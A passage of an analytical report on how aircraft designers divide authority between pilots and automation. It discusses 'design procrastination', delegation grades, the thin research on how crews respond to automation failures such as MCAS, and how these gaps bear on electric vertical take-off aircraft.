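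The evidence is strongest for the F-16, because its tests only had to show that the machine works. The published trials of systems whose safety depends on the pilot had 30 participants or fewer. Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong or people disagree about them, so the table cannot show how common each problem is.

### Design procrastination

Design procrastination means that designers leave open who decides in a given situation, so the operator has to settle it during use. It is a descriptive label, not an established engineering term. One sign of it is that operators must monitor the automation but lack the means to do so. Another is that a procedure or training course substitutes for a design decision.

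*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025), a NASA paper on electric aircraft that take off vertically, calls the situation behind the first sign an authority–responsibility mismatch. One agent may carry out an activity, but another is responsible for the outcome. The responsible agent then has the extra work of monitoring the other.

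One example is an automatic hover mode for aircraft that shift lift from their wings to their rotors. These aircraft can be hard to control during the shift, so engineers have proposed automating it. The mode could engage by itself below a certain speed, control only how quickly the aircraft slows down, or bring it all the way to a chosen hover point. Each version gives the pilot something different to watch, so the designers cannot know what the displays must show until they choose one.

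A team at Pennsylvania State University, whose work the paper reviews, simulated a day of drone deliveries to study monitoring of this kind. Five electric aircraft flew 60 flights, and one had a failing battery that would eventually leave it without enough energy to finish a flight. The team varied which agents had which information and when they checked it. No arrangement detected the fault perfectly, and accuracy depended heavily on both factors. Overloaded agents also put off their checks until it was too late. The agents were computer models, so the simulation shows how monitoring can fail but not how often people would miss the fault.

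Neogi and colleagues also point out that a 1951 report called people poor *passive* monitors, though it is often cited as showing that they are bad at monitoring in general. Designers can therefore improve monitoring by giving the pilot an active part in the task.

The second sign is in guidance for pilots. The Flight Safety Foundation cites one manufacturer's advice that pilots choose the level of automation that suits their task. It also reports that EASA began its work on an automation policy by listing more than 100 problems between crews and automation. A panel then considered how design and training could further reduce each one. Training works well for predictable behaviour that pilots can practise, but less well when the designers have not decided what the automation should do.

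Wang, in *Common problems and essential questions for automation in aviation*, lists questions for manufacturers and flight instructors. One is whether automation should change a setting only after the pilot approves, or change it and then inform the pilot. Another is whether the pilot can take over more safely by overriding the automation while it is engaged or by disengaging it. Wang, an executive at Ribbit, a Canadian company that develops autonomous aircraft, adapted the list from a 1980 NASA report. The questions are still useful more than forty years later, but a manufacturer has to answer them before an instructor can teach the answers.

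Both signs also appear where designers had made a clear decision. Boeing had decided that MCAS would act and that the pilot could stop it, though this decision rested on a poor assumption about pilots. Crews knew too little about MCAS to monitor it, and Boeing relied on a memorised procedure to deal with its failures. The A330's designers had likewise settled who would fly after the autopilot disconnected, but they had not given that pilot an explanation of the fault or time to understand it.

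The label fits four other rows better. In the European trials with a resting pilot, the captain remained legally in command, but the procedure barred them from taking part for 15 minutes. Garmin had decided who was in charge only for when no pilot could fly, so the conscious crew over Colorado had to work out their own role. Pilots are allowed to disregard a false terrain warning, but they have little guidance on when to do so. EASA's draft is the mildest case, because the manufacturer would still have to make the missing decisions before certification.

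The two signs therefore show that a pilot lacks something needed to use authority, but not whether the designers postponed the decision or made a bad one. This matters because designers who postponed the decision still have to make it, while those who made a bad one need better evidence about pilots and often a new design.

Postponing the decision also weakens the safety assessment. Analysts using the standard method must describe how the crew will respond to each failure. Neogi and colleagues note that nobody can start an assessment without knowing the aircraft's functions, which depend on how people and machines will share the work. If that division is undecided, analysts have to guess it, and the severity grade depends on their guess.

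If the guess is wrong, the operator may get the blame. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), a critique of the American government's levels of driving automation, argues that carmakers and regulators must prevent foreseeable accidents and cannot simply blame the driver, just as aircraft designers cannot simply blame pilots.

### When leaving the choice open is good design

Designers may also have good reasons to leave decisions to the user. The Open University Business School's *Flight Deck to Desktop* describes Albert Cherns's principle of minimal critical specification, under which designers fix only what is essential and let workers adapt a tool to their circumstances. Cherns had factories in mind, where people usually have more time than pilots to correct a poor choice.

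Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman applied a similar idea to automation in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (2007). They saw problems with automation whose role never changes and with adaptive automation, which changes its own role. They preferred adaptable automation, where a person delegates tasks to the machine as a manager would to an employee. The person and the machine need a shared model that breaks each task into smaller ones, so that the person can delegate in as much detail as the situation requires. The expected benefits include better awareness, a more balanced workload and better performance.

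Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, had already defined seven grades of delegated authority.

| Grade | What the automation may do |
|---|---|
| Full | Decide and act without reporting |
| Inform | Decide and act, then report; the supervisor cannot override |
| Override | Act unless the supervisor intervenes |
| Approval | Make a plan and act once the supervisor approves |
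| Recommend | Suggest a plan; the supervisor decides and chooses who carries it out |
| Monitor | Comment on the supervisor's own plan |
| None | Nothing |

The Approval grade is management by consent, and the Override grade is management by exception. A supervisor can assign different grades to different parts of one job. A drone might need approval for its take-off plan, have full authority to fly to the target, and only recommend how to photograph it.

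Miller admits that an override may come too late or make the system unstable. He leaves the supervisor to manage this, perhaps with some help, which is a small case of design procrastination. But he also says the problem may rule out some grades for some systems and makes experiments with human operators more important.

*Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) describes delegation as a contract in which the supervisor will not blame a subordinate who stays within the agreed limits. The contract cannot cover everything, so it depends on shared background assumptions. For example, many drones return to a set point if they lose their control signal, so the system should warn the supervisor before starting a delegated task that would use up the fuel needed to return. Miller calls delegation "not a panacea" because explicit instructions and background assumptions can still combine in unexpected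 ways.

Deliberate deferral differs from procrastination in how much the designer has settled about the open choice in advance. A designer who defers deliberately decides who will choose, limits the options, tests each one and sets a default in case nobody chooses. The person choosing also has enough time and information. All these conditions are met when a pilot switches between the autopilot and manual flight in a quiet cruise. The crew over Colorado had time, and Autoland would carry on by default if they did nothing, but Garmin had not approved Autoland for use under the supervision of a healthy crew.

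If a fixed rule would be right in 90% of situations and all mistakes were equally harmful, leaving the choice to the crew would be safer only if they chose correctly more than 90% of the time. That seems plausible when they have an hour to plan a diversion, but much less so in the four seconds that Boeing allowed for a response to MCAS.

Designers can also let the automation learn what the user wants, as Collins Aerospace did with its prototype copilot. According to Neogi and colleagues, the researchers trained it on a scripted pilot's responses to warnings about position errors, and the learned preferences settled after about 35 of 50 trials. The result depended on the starting values, and a different rule for ending the training might have produced a different warning threshold. The designers' choices therefore influence what looks like the pilot's preference.

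Sometimes the organisation that uses a system decides how much authority the automation has. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's Aegis combat system. It finds that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their training and procedures can encourage people to rely too much on automation. It also advises designers to justify any departure from an established design philosophy and explain it to existing users. Boeing did not explain the change to airline pilots when it gave MCAS more authority.

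### How scarce the research is

Researchers have published many studies of people working with automation, but they use different terms. In his slides, *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, O'Neill attributes the impression of a scattered literature partly to the lack of common criteria for what counts as a human-autonomy team. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (2020), a review he wrote with Schelble, Barron and colleagues, found 76 empirical articles and reported clear and consistent findings in some areas and many gaps in others.

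*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a more recent review, covers 104 studies published between 2015 and 2025. The studies most often examined performance, followed by trust, and aviation was among the better represented fields. In the review's list, arranged mostly by topic, six studies have autonomy as their only topic, and one of these concerns aviation.

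These figures do not measure how much research covers intermediate levels of authority, because the review sorts its studies by topic and field of use. A study of trust or communication may also involve a system that the pilot can override. The review's dates also exclude older work, such as Olson and Sarter's experiments on consent. Calling the research scarce is therefore a judgement, and it is best supported for research on how qualified crews behave when automation they rely on fails or misleads them.

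Only nine of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis measured performance after a failure, and only one of the five that Jamieson and Skraaning compared did so. David Kaber disagrees with Jamieson and Skraaning about levels of automation, but he agrees that research should move away from artificial tasks and towards the problems that designers of real systems face.

Neogi and colleagues likewise find "scant research" that would let designers fully predict what happens when people and machines change roles, especially in unforeseen situations. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of workshops, identifies a lack of test facilities and methods for measuring how well people and autonomous systems work together in realistic conditions. Both groups have an interest in more such research, since Neogi and colleagues present NASA-funded projects and the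 workshop report recommends a network of new institutes, but the small number of relevant trials in the table supports their findings.

Researchers may also have too few systems in service to study. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose work Neogi and colleagues review, examined 101 interactions between components of aerospace systems for nine patterns of joint control, including shared authority, transfers of authority and authority that changes during operation. Systems not yet in service tended to show more of these patterns. The sample came mostly from the research literature and may not be representative, but the finding suggests that designs are becoming more complicated before anyone has much experience with them.

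### Why evidence about crews is thin

Research is thin partly because failures are rare. The A330 and A340 had one sudden dive like that of Qantas 72 in 28 million flight hours. Showing that fewer than 1% of crews would miss a failure takes about 300 crews without a miss, which at that rate would require 8.4 billion flight hours. Simulators can stage failures much more often, but each crew can be surprised by its first failure only once, so a trial needs many crews. The European researchers could recruit only five of the ten crews they wanted for one experiment. These limits make good evidence hard to gather, but they do not explain why Boeing's simulator tests left out the alerts that would accompany the failure, since adding them would not have required more pilots.

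Human reliability is also hard to quantify, and manufacturers have little reason to try because safety assessments do not require a figure for it. A manufacturer that is allowed to assume pilots will respond correctly gains nothing from a trial, and a bad result could raise the severity grade and force a redesign. Yet even a fairly imprecise trial could show that pilots need far longer than the assumed four seconds to respond.

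Researchers also know more about pilots' errors than about their successes. A working group reported to the FAA in 2013 on major incidents in which pilots had prevented a possible catastrophe. According to Neogi and colleagues, equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and no procedure covered the malfunction in over 45% of those cases, or about a quarter of all the incidents. A designer who takes a task away from pilots may also remove some of the knowledge they use to handle such malfunctions.

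Dividing the work between specialists has probably done more harm than either of these difficulties. In the process Neogi and colleagues describe, safety engineers use a description of the crew's expected response, but a separate human-factors team does the analysis behind it. After the 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked the two SAE committees responsible for these fields to address human considerations in safety assessments. A joint subcommittee has started drafting reports on how the specialists should work together.

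Manufacturers test crew responses under internal procedures, so some of the missing research may exist in company files, but unpublished results do little for other manufacturers or for outside researchers who want to check them. The industry also has no established document on how to validate assumptions about crew responses or what evidence is enough.

The same separation affects security. The European security method does not require a trial of how pilots respond to false data. Topcu and colleagues warn that postponing progress in safety, security or privacy may undermine progress in the other two. The separation fits more of the table than any other explanation, covering MCAS, false warnings and some of the questions that EASA's draft leaves open.

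The pilot's final authority may also make research seem less necessary, because the law appears to have settled who decides. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper from the standards body ASTM, shows how much is still undecided. In an emergency, only the pilot in command, not the company operating the flight, may depart from the rules. ASTM asks whether the pilot must use this authority in real time or could do so by configuring the automation beforehand. It also suggests that operators might include some emergency actions in their approved procedures. But the rule giving pilots final authority cannot explain much of the shortage of research, because regulators have certified Airbus's hard limits under that rule after detailed flight tests.

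ASTM also asks whether the company that built an automated system or the one that configured and operates it should be accountable for the system's decisions. It leans towards the operator and compares this to outsourced maintenance, where an airline is still responsible for a repair shop's work. The comparison works only if the operator can find out enough about the automation. ASTM therefore wants operators to be able to see how the automation makes decisions and to configure it to follow their own procedures.

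Morris and Young, in *On the Transition and Migration of Flight Functions in the Airspace System*, expect that if automation eventually takes over practically all control, almost all operational risk will move to designers, especially those who verify the designs. At intermediate levels, manufacturers and operators share the risk, so each may expect the other to provide the evidence. The cases offer only limited support for this, since Boeing was clearly responsible for showing that MCAS met the rules, but its evidence about pilots was weak.

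Commercial incentives matter too, although they are harder to demonstrate. MITRE's *Lessons Lost Automation in Aviation Guidelines* (2021) cites a 1977 article by Edwards, who found little or no systematic attempt to design automation around human abilities and limits. His five criteria for choosing automation were cost benefit, commercial competition, engineering feasibility, reliability and accuracy. More recently, secrecy has limited what outsiders know about planned single-pilot cockpits and about which requirements were relaxed for Autoland. A company may have good reasons to protect a design, but doing so prevents others from learning from its evidence.

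The cases point most strongly to two causes: certification has allowed manufacturers to assume how crews will respond, and no single group of specialists has been responsible for testing that assumption. Failures are rare and trials are costly, which makes the problem worse, but regulators could address the two main causes without waiting for more accidents.

### Evidence for electric aircraft

Electric vertical take-off aircraft make these gaps more urgent. Neogi and colleagues expect them to carry one pilot or none and to fly low over cities, with a computer between the pilot's controls and the rotors. If an eight-rotor aircraft's rotor control system fails completely, it is unclear whether a pilot could recover. An assessment should therefore rely on the pilot only if the pilot would have enough time, understand the situation and still have the necessary skill.

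Designers will have no long record of similar flights for many of these failures, so they will need new studies of how pilots respond. They also need to identify dangerous situations before they can test them. Researchers at Iowa State University warn that formal verification, which proves properties of a model mathematically, cannot be trusted if the model leaves out an important scenario. They extend STPA to look for such omissions before verification begins.

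The MIT team extended STPA in a different way, to look for unsafe combinations of actions. If the pilot and the automation can each command a climb, both might do so, only one might, or neither might because each expects the other to act. Ten independent yes-or-no commands produce 1,024 combinations, too many to examine comfortably by hand. The method therefore starts with broad groups of actions and examines the potentially dangerous ones in more detail. It covers gaps and overlaps in authority, and problems in handing authority from one party to the other. Like STPA, it does not give probabilities.

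Neogi and colleagues propose introducing these aircraft in stages, starting with work such as fighting wildfires and hurricane relief, where the benefits may justify more risk. Operators would collect data to detect problems before they cause accidents. This would help with a dilemma Topcu and colleagues describe, that aircraft need assurance before widespread use but can't be fully assured without it. But experience from firefighting may transfer poorly to routine passenger flights because the pilots, weather and landing sites would be different.

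Industry standards would follow once the research is mature enough, but designers can decide who has authority before then. They could fly the first missions under a fixed rule for who may overrule whom, record how often crews use their override and whether it works in time, and change the rule if the data show it is unsafe.
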